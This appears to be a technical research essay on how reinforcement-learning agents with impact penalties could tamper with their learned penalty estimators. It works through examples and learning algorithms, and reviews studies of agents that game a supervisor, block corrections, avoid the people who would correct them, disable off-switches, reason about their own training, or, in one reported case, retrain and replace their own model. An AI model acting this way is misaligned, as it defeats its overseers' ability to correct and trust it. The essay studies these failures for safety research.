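Another path, $A_1 \to S_2 \to P_2 \to R_2$, lowers the penalty by changing the agent's situation, as when a robot moves away from a crate it might otherwise have broken. The designers usually want this. The path through the data carries ordinary learning as well as tampering. In the reward model, the designers know which values the parameters should have and could treat any other value as an error, but they don't know the correct values of $\theta_2$, which training is meant to find. An auditor therefore still needs the designers' list of assumptions to classify a particular influence as tampering.

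The rule also shows what the auditor can leave out. The agent has no incentive to tamper with the estimators' parameters before its first action, $\theta_1$, because it acts too late to affect them. Suppose the engineers watch the penalties on a dashboard. Arrows lead into the dashboard, but if none lead from it to a reward, the agent has no incentive to falsify what it shows. If the engineers lower $\lambda$ whenever the dashboard looks reassuring, they add an arrow from the dashboard to later rewards, and the agent could then have an incentive. The SafeLife experiments froze the auxiliary network, so the path through $\theta_2$ was missing and the diagram rules out an incentive to tamper with the network's training.

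The diagram needs separate arrows for the estimator's inputs. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the inputs to a reward function as a separate problem, and illustrate it with another version of rocks and diamonds. In that version the agent can add fake diamonds to its own observations, and it earns the most reward by filling its view with them. If an estimator is still learning, a faked camera image can affect the reward both through $\theta_2$ and directly through $P_2$. Freezing the estimator removes only the path through $\theta_2$.

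*Agent Incentives* points out that control incentives do not include side effects. If a robot's best route happens to shake a camera loose, and no reward depends on that camera, the diagram correctly shows no incentive to do this, even though taking the route will loosen the camera.

### The grab example

This example is new, and its numbers are hypothetical, except for $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in *Conservative Agency*.

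A robot makes two decisions. At step 1 it can wait or tamper, and neither earns any reward. At step 2 it can take the no-op, for a reward of 0, or grab a master key, for a primary reward of 0.5. The only auxiliary reward has a true value of 10 if the robot grabs the key and 5 if it takes the no-op, because the key opens doors the robot could not otherwise get through. Nothing after step 2 affects the robot's reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

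If the estimates are accurate, the penalty for grabbing is 5 and the scale is also 5, so

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(\text{grab}) = 0.5 - 0.67 \times \frac{|10 - 5|}{5} = -0.17.$$

The no-op always has a penalty of zero, since the formula compares it with itself. The robot therefore leaves the key alone and earns 0, as the designers intended.

Now suppose that tampering adds a false transition to the training data. With a learning rate of 0.5, a false transition with a target of 1 moves the estimate for grabbing halfway from 10 to 1, which is 5.5. The reward for grabbing becomes

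$$R_{\text{AUP}}(\text{grab}) = 0.5 - 0.67 \times \frac{|5.5 - 5|}{5} = 0.433.$$

At step 1, this is worth $0.9 \times 0.433 = 0.39$ and waiting is worth 0, so the robot tampers and then takes the key. Scored with exact value functions, the same behaviour would have a return of $0.9 \times (-0.17)$, or about $-0.15$.

The impact penalty doesn't discourage the tampering itself. Assuming step 1 gives no auxiliary reward, the robot's auxiliary value is 9 whether it waits or tampers at step 1, because it can still grab the key at step 2. An accurate estimator would estimate that tampering has no impact, since damaging an estimator doesn't change what the robot can do.

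The robot could also distort the estimate for the no-op. Raising it from 5 to 9.5 is a change of 4.5, the same size as before, and again leaves a difference of 0.5. But it also raises the scale to 9.5, so the robot earns slightly more:

| Estimators | Estimate for grab | Estimate for no-op | Penalty divided by scale | Reward for grabbing | Best return from step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 | 5 | 1 | −0.17 | 0 |
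| Grab estimate cut | 5.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.433 | 0.39 |
| No-op estimate raised | 10 | 9.5 | 0.053 | 0.465 | 0.42 |
| Both estimates raised by 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.15 |

Much smaller errors would also make grabbing worthwhile, and they would only have to last until the robot acts. The robot gains from grabbing when the ratio of penalty to scale is below $0.5/0.67$, or about 0.75. This happens if the grab estimate falls below about 8.73 or the no-op estimate rises above about 5.73.

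A heavier penalty does little to remove the incentive to tamper. If tampering cuts the grab estimate to 5.5, it earns the robot $0.45 - 0.09\lambda$, which stays positive until $\lambda$ reaches 5, whereas an honest robot would stop grabbing the key once $\lambda$ passed 0.5. When $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the robot would take the key even without tampering, but it still gains $0.81\lambda$ by tampering first. The gain is therefore largest, at about 0.41, when the penalty is just severe enough to stop an honest robot from grabbing the key. If tampering cuts the grab estimate to 5, the penalty disappears and no value of $\lambda$ removes the incentive.

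Whether tampering is worthwhile also depends on what the robot knows. Suppose that tampering works only with probability $p$, and that the robot can read the new estimates before deciding whether to grab the key. The diagram would show this as an information link from $\theta_2$ to $A_2$. The robot can then choose to grab the key only when tampering has worked. Its return is $0.39p$, so tampering is worthwhile however unlikely it is to succeed. Without the link, the robot has to choose without knowing whether tampering has worked, and grabbing the key is worthwhile on average only if $0.433p - 0.17(1-p)$ is positive, which means $p$ must be above about 0.28. Hiding the estimates would therefore deter some attempts, although a robot that repeats the task many times could learn from its rewards how often tampering works.

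Using many auxiliary rewards gives some protection, depending on the kind of error. Suppose there are thirty estimators, all with the values 10 and 5. Cutting the grab estimate from 10 to 5.5 in one of them barely changes the total, and the robot would have to do this to nine before grabbing became worthwhile. But if the robot can raise both values in a single estimator by more than 51, this enlarges the shared scale enough to make grabbing worthwhile, even though the other twenty-nine estimators are accurate. A faulty camera that supplies all thirty auxiliary rewards could distort all of them at once.

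The gain from tampering has an upper limit. As long as the scale is positive, the registered penalty can't fall below zero, so even a robot that removed the whole penalty would earn only 0.45, the same as a robot that never had one. An auditor can therefore calculate an upper bound on the gain by subtracting the best return with an accurate penalty from the best return with no penalty. Tampering with a reward function has no such limit unless the function has a maximum.

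The limit disappears if a no-op estimate can become negative, because the scale may then be negative too. If tampering moved the no-op estimate to $-5$, the penalty would be 15 and the scale $-5$. Their ratio would be $-3$, so subtracting the scaled penalty would add to the reward for grabbing, making it 2.51. Naiff and Goel write the scale with absolute values, which would give a ratio of 3 and a reward of $-1.51$. Anyone who implements the penalty should check whether the code takes absolute values.

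All these calculations assume that the agent foresees how tampering will change its later penalties and maximises the reward it will observe after tampering. Other kinds of learner may not act on the incentive to tamper.

### An incentive to stay ignorant

The robot in the grab example corrupts an accurate estimate. A second example, also new, shows a subtler incentive that can arise without any false data, because the penalty formula may reward an agent for not finding something out.

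Suppose the robot can open a sealed crate for a primary reward of 0.5. Half of all crates contain tools, which raise the robot's auxiliary value by 4. The rest contain a corrosive liquid that damages its gripper and lowers the value by 4. A label on each crate identifies its contents. The no-op value is 5, and the discount factor and $\lambda$ are the same as before. At step 1, the robot chooses whether to scan the label, which would let the estimator distinguish the two kinds of crate. At step 2, it can open the crate or do nothing.

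Without the label, an estimator that has learned from many crates gives the average value for opening one, which is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 5$. This equals the value of the no-op, so the registered penalty is zero and the robot can open the crate for the full 0.5. That is worth 0.45 at step 1. After a scan, the estimate is either 9 or 1. Either way the difference from the no-op is 4, and the reward for opening the crate is

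$$0.5 - 0.67 \times \tfrac{4}{5} = -0.036.$$

The robot then leaves the crate closed and earns 0. Scanning the label has cost it 0.45, so it does better not to scan.

The cause is that the formula averages before it takes the absolute value. If $\Delta$ is the uncertain change in ability, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\Delta]\big| \le \mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big],$$

because gains and losses can cancel on the left but not on the right. With the scale held fixed, learning more about an action can therefore only raise its expected penalty or leave it unchanged. The penalty rises only if the action might either increase or decrease the agent's ability. If some crates raised the value by 4 and others by 2, in equal numbers, the difference would be 3 before scanning and still 3 on average afterwards.

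The incentive also exists only if there is something to learn. If chance determined the outcome only after the crate was open, no label could predict it. Exact Q-functions would then show no impact either, because they are also averages. That would be a weakness in the impact measure, but it would give the robot no reason to avoid information.

As with other kinds of neglect, whether leaving the label unscanned counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed. The path rule flags the incentive either way, because scanning affects the data, the estimator and the penalty.

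Both orders of averaging appear in the literature. Naiff and Goel's review includes one measure that takes the expected size of the change in a set of features, and another that takes the absolute difference between two expected utilities. The second would have the same problem as AUP. Naiff and Goel do not discuss how the choice affects an agent's incentive to learn. Krakovna and colleagues average over time instead. To capture delayed effects, they average each value over the future time steps that would follow if the agent did nothing more, before comparing the action with the baseline. An early gain in ability can therefore cancel a later loss, though this involves no uncertainty because their gridworlds are deterministic.

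Averaging the absolute changes instead removes the incentive. The penalty for an unscanned crate is then based on $\tfrac{1}{2}|4| + \tfrac{1}{2}|{-4}| = 4$, the same as for a scanned one. The robot leaves the crate closed whether or not it scans the label, so it gains nothing by not scanning. With correct probabilities, the penalty before learning always equals the expected penalty after learning.

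The new rule can even give the robot an incentive to gather information. Suppose half the crates are empty and opening them changes nothing, while opening any of the others changes the robot's ability by 4. Opening an unscanned crate then changes its ability by 2 on average, which gives a reward of 0.232 and a return of 0.21 from step 1. A robot that scans the labels can open only the empty crates, for a return of 0.225, so it has a small incentive to scan.

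This requires estimates for each possibility as well as the overall average. Designers could get them by training separate estimators for different possibilities, such as one for crates with tools and another for crates with corrosive liquid. They would have to compare opening the crate with the no-op under the same possibility each time, or unrelated differences, such as whether a delivery arrives, would count as the robot's impact. If the scale also varies between possibilities, they would have to average the whole ratio of penalty to scale. The change does not protect against false data, because a robot that made every crate appear empty would lower its registered penalty under either rule.

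## Which kinds of learner act on the incentive

In the grab example, the robot earns more registered reward if it corrupts its estimator before taking the key. But tampering becomes more common only if the training process, or the agent's own planning, gives it credit for the lower penalty that comes later, and learning algorithms differ a good deal in how they assign credit.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. A causal diagram and a worked example can show that an incentive is present, but an auditor must examine the learning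 algorithm to find out whether it is revealed.

### Learning from one step at a time

Suppose the engineers restore accurate estimators before every episode of the grab example, and that the robot observes the same thing at step 2 whether it waited or tampered. If it learns by Q-learning, it moves the value of both step-1 actions towards

$$0.9 \max_{a'} Q(s_2, a').$$

Tampering and waiting both lead to the same observed state $s_2$, so their Q-values approach the same number. Tampering raises the reward for grabbing the key, but Q-learning credits the increase to grabbing. If tampering carried a penalty of even 0.01, the robot would learn to wait.

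The robot can benefit from tampering even if it has no preference for it. If tampering carries no penalty and the robot chooses at random whether to do it, it tampers in half its episodes. The reward for grabbing then averages $0.5 \times 0.433 - 0.5 \times 0.17 = 0.13$, which beats the no-op, so the robot learns to take the key in every episode. Any rate of accidental tampering above about 28% has the same effect.

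Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, instead of the highest available value. It is also indifferent to tampering here, because that value also belongs to $s_2$ and does not depend on how the robot got there.

This changes if tampering leaves a trace that the robot can observe, such as a covered camera. The robot then distinguishes two versions of $s_2$. Grabbing the key is worth 0.433 after tampering and −0.17 otherwise, so the robot takes the key only after tampering, and the next update carries $0.9 \times 0.433 = 0.39$ back to the value of tampering. A neural network that remembers its own recent actions can learn the same distinction without seeing the camera. An auditor who knows that an agent uses one-step Q-learning therefore still needs to ask what the agent observes and remembers.

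The model-free agent in *Conservative Agency* was a one-step Q-learner whose state did not include the estimators' values, so it probably had little tendency to look for ways to corrupt them.

### When something overrides the agent's actions

Q-learning overlooks tampering in this case because its update assumes that the observed state contains everything relevant to future reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what happens when a different assumption fails, namely that the environment carries out whatever action the agent chooses. For example, a supervisor might override a dangerous action, or damage to a robot's arm might prevent the chosen movement.

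Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nothing ever overrode the agent, provided that training keeps covering every action in every state. The Q-learning target uses the value of the best next action, as though the agent could always take it. Sarsa's result depends on which action its update uses. The version they call Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, and it ignores overrides just as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the environment executed. If it converges, it avoids states where overrides will reduce its reward, but it doesn't adjust its current action to avoid triggering an override. Evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, learn both to avoid such states and to adjust the current action.

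Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in an environment with a flawed reward function, where the agent can choose to work in simulation or in reality. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in either place. If the agent is in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the episode, and the agent gets a reward of −3. In 10% of episodes, the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose. Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The table adds an honest policy for comparison, and the averages follow from the environment's rules.

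| Learner | Chooses to work in | Behaviour in simulation | Attempted behaviour in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | reality | completes the task | exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | reality | completes the task | completes the task | 1.8 |

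The evolution strategy produced an agent that behaves well where the supervisor looks but exploits the flaw where doing so yields the most reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because these agents make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring overrides led Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa to leave an off-switch alone in one gridworld, but in another it led them to drink whisky that made their later moves erratic. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the off-switch and learned to avoid the whisky. Earlier researchers had suggested that this difference separates off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning from on-policy ones such as Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, so the distinction is not a reliable guide to how a learner will respond to overrides.

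The finding about Q-learning may not carry over to impact penalties. An override changes which action the environment executes, which the Q-learning target leaves out, whereas a corrupted estimator changes the reward, which the target includes. A Q-learner that would never learn to disable the off-switch could therefore still learn to tamper with an estimator once it could observe the result. The finding about evolution strategies transfers more directly, because any method that responds only to the total registered reward will favour tampering that raises it, whether or not the agent can observe what happened to the estimators.

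### Returns that span estimator updates

Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE add up the rewards that follow an action and make the action more likely when the total is high. If the estimators change while those rewards are coming in, the total includes the effect of the change, so these methods can reinforce tampering even when the agent cannot observe the estimators.

If the robot in the grab example takes the key with probability $g$, the average return is about $0.39g$ for tampering and $-0.15g$ for waiting. REINFORCE therefore makes tampering more likely as long as the robot sometimes takes the key. But taking the key has a positive average return only if the robot tampers in more than about 28% of episodes. If tampering starts out rare, training may stop the robot from taking the key before tampering becomes common, and a robot that never takes the key gains nothing by tampering.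 If the robot starts out taking the key half the time and tampering half the time, both become more common. Two runs of the same code could end very differently, so one run without tampering is weak evidence that a design is safe.

A delay between collecting data and updating the estimators weakens the credit an action gets for lowering later penalties, by an amount that depends on the discount factor. Suppose an action permanently lowers the penalty by 1 per step, starting 1,000 steps later. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is worth only about 0.004 when the agent acts. With $\gamma = 0.996$, close to the best setting in *Conservative Agency*, it is worth about 4.5. Noise from other events in those 1,000 steps would make the effect hard to learn, though a large batch of experience can average some of it out.

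Many implementations stop adding up rewards after a fixed number of steps and use a value function to estimate the rest. Tampering whose benefits come after the cut-off gets credit only if the value function's inputs contain information about the state of the estimators.

The SafeLife agents used PPO, a policy-gradient method that can give credit of this kind. Their protection therefore came from the frozen auxiliary network, not from the learning algorithm.

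### Short-horizon optimisation

One way to avoid reinforcing tampering is to train each action only on its immediate reward. An agent trained this way struggles with tasks that take several steps. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a second reward, based on an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without observing the action's consequences.

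Farquhar and colleagues used the path rule that applies to the grab example to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. An ordinary reinforcement learner may have an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent can still have an incentive to manipulate the current reward, including the overseer's approval.

One test uses a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, where the agent can tamper with a sensor. In the standard version, the agent moves around a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole, and earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver both. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Delivering one box therefore earns less than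 1, whereas blocking the camera and delivering both earns at least 1.5.

The researchers varied the agent's optimisation horizon from 1 to 50 steps. With a one-step horizon, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Blocking became more likely as the horizon grew. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that gave strong performance without tampering. In a separate comparison, averaged over 10 PPO runs of each kind, ordinary training converged on blocking the camera, while MONA converged on delivering a single box.

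MONA could also have worked by keeping the agent from discovering that it could block the camera. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked it. Training with MONA removed the blocking in about as many steps as it had taken to learn the intended behaviour from scratch.

Another experiment in the MONA paper is closer to estimator tampering, because the agent's first action helps set the standard for its second. A language model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it was writing trivial tests, typically the same test ten times, and incorrect code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

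Whether approval prevents reward hacking depends on where the approval comes from. In an experiment on loan decisions, the researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with the actual result of letting a frozen model finish the task. The agent learned to influence the frozen model, and the reward hacking returned. For an impact penalty, this suggests that the approval should not depend on estimators the agent helps to train.

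Short horizons suit AUP in one respect, since the auxiliary Q-values already account for the long term. A robot with a one-step horizon would still leave the master key alone, because the penalty for taking it arrives immediately, and it would have no reason to tamper with the estimators beforehand. But if the code updates the estimators with a transition before computing the penalty for that transition, an action may be able to reduce its own penalty, and a one-step horizon gives no protection against this.

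Farquhar and colleagues expected their method to reduce performance somewhat, because the agent cannot learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. They thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and proposed it mainly for much more capable ones.

### Selection among training runs

Designers usually compare different training runs and settings and keep the ones that score best. This selection can favor tampering even when no individual agent gets any credit for it.

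Krueger and colleagues demonstrated the effect with what they call a unit test, a very simple environment for checking whether an algorithm reveals a particular incentive. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. With a discount factor of zero, the agent is supposed to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. Agents trained with REINFORCE and this discount factor almost always defected.

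They then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards and each agent's horizon had not changed. Population-based training compared agents after their earlier moves had affected their rewards, so it favoured those whose earlier cooperation had raised their later rewards.

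Agents cooperated even when the interval was a single step, which a longer time scale cannot explain. Krueger and colleagues think this happens because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step. It therefore tends to receive the benefit of that earlier move, and the outer loop credits that benefit to its current policy.

The same correlation sometimes misled ordinary Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs the agent mostly cooperated, and in longer runs the behaviour persisted for 50,000 steps. This happened only when the researchers gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it in a favourable state; otherwise it always learned to defect. The result still weakens the argument that a one-step learner is safe when it cannot observe its estimators. If a robot habitually blocks a camera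 during some periods, its estimators will be corrupted during those periods, so blocking the camera may get credit for the low penalties that accompany it.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves agents between copies of the environment so that the benefits of each agent's actions go to the next agent. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its original level, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and one-step intervals. With Q-learning, it completely prevented agents from behaving mostly cooperatively.

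In a simulated news recommender, systems can improve their accuracy by changing what users like or by driving some users away. Population-based training made both changes happen faster. Context swapping, which moves the systems between copies of the environment, failed to make a significant difference. Krueger and colleagues believe the method is unsuitable when the copies drift apart, because the best behaviour may then differ between them.

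To use context swapping with an impact penalty, designers would have to give each copy of the environment its own estimators and rotate the agents among the copies. A robot that corrupted one set of estimators would then lower the penalty for its successor rather than for itself. Nobody appears to have tried this arrangement. It might work in simulation, but few companies have several interchangeable warehouses, and estimators that keep learning in separate places are likely to diverge, as the recommender's users did.

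Selection among training runs can favour tampering without any elaborate algorithm. If each run has a 1% chance of corrupting its own estimators, and corrupted runs register the highest reward, a designer who keeps the highest-scoring of 100 runs has a 63% chance of choosing a corrupted one. Designers can avoid this by ranking runs with a penalty that no run could have influenced.

### Agents that reason about their own training

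The learners discussed so far have to tamper by chance before training can reinforce it. A planner can work out that tampering is worth 0.39 without trying it, if its world model includes the effect of new data on the estimators. The nine-step planners in *Conservative Agency* treated their estimators as fixed, so they could not have found such a plan. A learned model might represent the effect without anyone intending it. If it predicts rewards from the agent's past actions, it may learn that penalties fall after certain actions, even if it doesn't describe the estimators. How the planner uses this knowledge depends on whether it scores plans with its current estimators or with the ones it expects to have later.

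Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, later questioned whether trained agents seek reward at all. According to *Reward is not the optimization target*, reward reinforces the thinking that led to it, and an agent trained this way need not care about reward itself. Turner imagines an AI whose training has reinforced thoughts about trash. The AI considers pressing a button that would reinforce the decision to press it. It may understand what the button does, but it has no motive to press it because its training has not reinforced thoughts about obtaining reinforcement. By the same reasoning, a robot trained to fetch pallets might know that covering a camera would lower its penalty and still have no interest in covering it.

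This is a good objection to the assumption that every trained agent will look for ways to reduce its penalty. It is much weaker against tampering that an agent discovers by accident. If a policy-gradient learner happens to cover the camera and higher rewards follow, training makes covering the camera more likely, whether or not the agent wants anything, as Turner's account of reinforcement predicts. The objection doesn't apply to a planner that chooses the plan with the highest predicted registered reward, because its designers have made that reward its objective. A language model that reasons about its own training is harder to classify, because its motives come from training but it can also think about what training will do to it.

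Some of this disagreement may be testable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which pressures during reinforcement learning make a given trait more common. Nobody has yet applied it to impact penalties, but it could in principle help show whether tampering increases because it lowers the penalties or for some other reason.

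There is evidence that language models can reason about their own training without prompting. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from standard evaluations at Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models. GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that training might reinforce its current actions and make similar ones more likely in future, and it took this into account when deciding how to act. Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". The evaluations did not mention training or future models. Their best guess is that the reasoning developed during reinforcement learning, out of the model's habits of seeking reward and of reasoning about how it was being tested. OpenAI has also described its own models reasoning about how they were being tested. By the end of one stage of reinforcement learning,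 this reasoning was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

In a related case, Cam (2026) reports in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, reinforces different behaviours.

Both models reasoned about how training changes behaviour, and GLM-5.3 connected its present actions with what later models would do. An agent needs the same ability to plan estimator tampering that it has never tried. But neither case involved an impact penalty, and neither is evidence that the model would use this ability to lower one. GLM-5.3 reasoned this way only occasionally, and it appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared.

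An agent also needs some way to affect the training. In controlled experiments by the security company Irregular, a coding agent on a routine maintenance task fine-tuned and replaced the model that ran both the application and future instances of the agent. Nobody had told it to train or replace anything. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, recommends special controls wherever agents have access to model weights, training tools and a means of deploying the result. An agent with similar access to its impact estimators could retrain or replace them directly, without distorting their training data.

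Cam suggests that AI companies remove information about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods from the training data of potentially dangerous models. Cam is confident that this would help somewhat, but says the case for it rests largely on intuition and conceptual argument. For impact penalties, this would mean keeping the penalty code and the estimators' update schedule out of the training data. That might make it harder for a language model to plan tampering in advance, but it would do little to stop a robot from learning to tamper by trial and error, because the robot gets its information from its own rewards.

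## Scoring future actions with the current estimators

An agent that plans ahead must choose which estimators to score future steps with. If it uses the ones it expects to have by then, it can improve a plan's score by adding a step that corrupts them. Under *current-estimator evaluation*, the agent scores every future step with the estimators it has now, even if it expects them to change, so a step that corrupts them does not directly raise the plan's score.

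Write $\theta_t$ for the estimators' parameters at time $t$, and $P(s,a;\theta)$ for the registered penalty, already divided by its scale, that estimators with parameters $\theta$ would give. At time $k$, a standard agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k}^{m} \gamma^{t-k}\big[R(S_t,A_t) - \lambda P(S_t,A_t;\theta_t)\big],$$

where $m$ is the last step. An agent that uses current-estimator evaluation maximises

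$$\sum_{t=k}^{m} \gamma^{t-k}\big[R(S_t,A_t) - \lambda P(S_t,A_t;\theta_k)\big].$$

Only one subscript differs. The estimators keep learning, and at time $k+1$ the agent plans again with $\theta_{k+1}$, so corrections still affect its behaviour. The causal diagram no longer has an arrow from $\theta_2$ to $P_2$. The first decision now depends on a score computed with $\theta_1$, which the agent cannot influence because it is set before the agent acts.

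Nobody appears to have published this method for impact estimators. It comes from work on reward and utility functions, and one of the guarantees from that work does not hold for estimators.

### Origins of the method

Everitt and colleagues suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent that can change its own reward function. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program searches for proofs while it works, and it carries out a rewrite only after proving that this gives higher utility than leaving the code unchanged. The proof uses the current utility function, so the program would switch to a function that is easier to satisfy only if it proved that the switch was useful according to the current one. The drawback is that the program passes up any improvement whose value it cannot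 prove.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes a version by Orseau and Ring that needs no proofs, in which the agent adopts whichever program has the highest expected value. Hibbard proved that an agent that changes its policy only for a strict improvement will never change its policy, and so will keep its utility function. The proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program.

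Hibbard's comment on this result matters more for impact estimators than the result itself. The proof seems to imply that the agent would also refuse a more accurate model of the world. Hibbard answers that an agent cannot use its existing model to judge in advance whether another model would predict better. On this view, the agent should learn a better model from what has already happened, while keeping its utility function fixed when it evaluates future actions.

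An impact estimator is part of what the agent maximises, but its contents are predictions about what the agent could achieve. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a similar case, in which the utility function is computed from a learned model of the environment and so changes as the model becomes more accurate.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) compares three ways for an agent to value a future in which it has modified itself. In its example, a chess program discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future with the utility function it will have by then, so it makes the replacement. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions. Self-modification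 therefore doesn't change the values it calculates, and it may modify itself even in ways that damage its own circuits. A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it foresees that a modified version of itself would act differently. In the chess example, it keeps its utility function because replacing it would lead it to play worse chess.

"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" proves that if an agent foresees the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function, all its optimal policies make only harmless changes to the agent, however they break ties. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy does so. The paper concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only when the agent meets both conditions.

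They also listed problems with realistic agents. Such an agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a faulty utility function. If learning would change its utility function, it has an incentive to stop learning. It may also switch off its own exploration, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility. These problems are serious for an impact penalty because its estimators start out wrong and need both exploration and learning to improve.

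Later work was more favourable to the method. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) called it "an elegant solution", and Everitt and colleagues presented versions of both the ignorant and the realistic agent as legitimate designs with different uses.

### Two assumptions about later choices

Scoring future actions with the current estimators doesn't determine which actions an agent expects to take. Its estimators will change, so it may later choose differently than it would now. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. In their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, an agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again to make room for diamonds after its reward function changes.

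An *update-considering agent* foresees such reversals because it predicts how its estimators will change and what it will then do. It scores those future actions with its current estimators. An *update-ignoring agent* plans as if its current estimators would guide all its later choices. Everitt and colleagues call these agents TI-considering and TI-ignoring.

In the grab example, if the estimates start out accurate, an update-considering robot foresees that tampering would lead it to take the master key at step 2. Its current estimators score that outcome at −0.15 and waiting at 0, so it doesn't tamper. If an accident were about to corrupt the estimator, the robot would give up as much as 0.15 to prevent the corruption.

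An update-ignoring robot assumes that it will leave the key alone at step 2 whatever happens to the estimator, so tampering and waiting are both worth 0. It therefore has no reason to tamper, but it also has no reason to guard against accidents.

Now suppose the grab estimate starts too low, at 5.5, and an honest correction to 10 will arrive after step 1 unless the robot blocks it. Under the current estimators, taking the key is worth 0.433 at step 2, or 0.39 at step 1. An update-considering robot predicts that it won't take the key if the correction arrives, so it gains 0.39 by blocking the correction. An update-ignoring robot expects to take the key either way, so it lets the correction through as long as doing so doesn't lower its score. It then leaves the key alone when it plans again at step 2.

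| Starting estimate for grab | Choice at step 1 | Value to a standard agent | Value to an update-considering agent | Value to an update-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (accurate) | Tamper | 0.39 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 10 (accurate) | Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.5 (too low) | Block the correction | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 5.5 (too low) | Allow the correction | 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

When the estimate starts too low, the update-considering robot behaves no better than the standard one. It protects whatever estimators it has, including ones that are too strict. If the key's true auxiliary value were 5.5 but the estimate were 10, the designers would want the robot to take the key. An update-considering robot would block the correction of this estimate too, because taking the key counts as a loss under its current estimators.

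The rocks and diamonds example has the same pattern. An optimal update-considering agent avoids the user, who would correct its reward function, and collects rocks. An update-ignoring agent does not avoid the user, so it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes more broadly from this line of work that an agent may treat the people who specify and enforce its goal as one more part of the environment to shape. For an update-considering robot, those people would include the engineers who maintain its estimators.

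An agent can also escape the effects of a correction without blocking it. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent whose predictive model is about to change could preserve its objective by making a matching change to its reward function. In the grab example, the robot could let the grab estimate rise to 10 and raise the no-op estimate to 9.5. It would then take the key at step 2, the action its earlier estimates favored. An auditor who checks only that corrections reach the estimator would miss this.

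The update-ignoring robot has a different weakness, which is that trivial advantages can decide between options it would otherwise score equally. If the quickest route to the key saves 0.01 but knocks out the camera that trains the estimator, the robot will take it. An update-considering robot with accurate estimates would refuse, since it would lose 0.15 to gain 0.01. The update-ignoring robot doesn't oppose corrections, but it will also skip one if receiving it requires a detour that loses 0.01.

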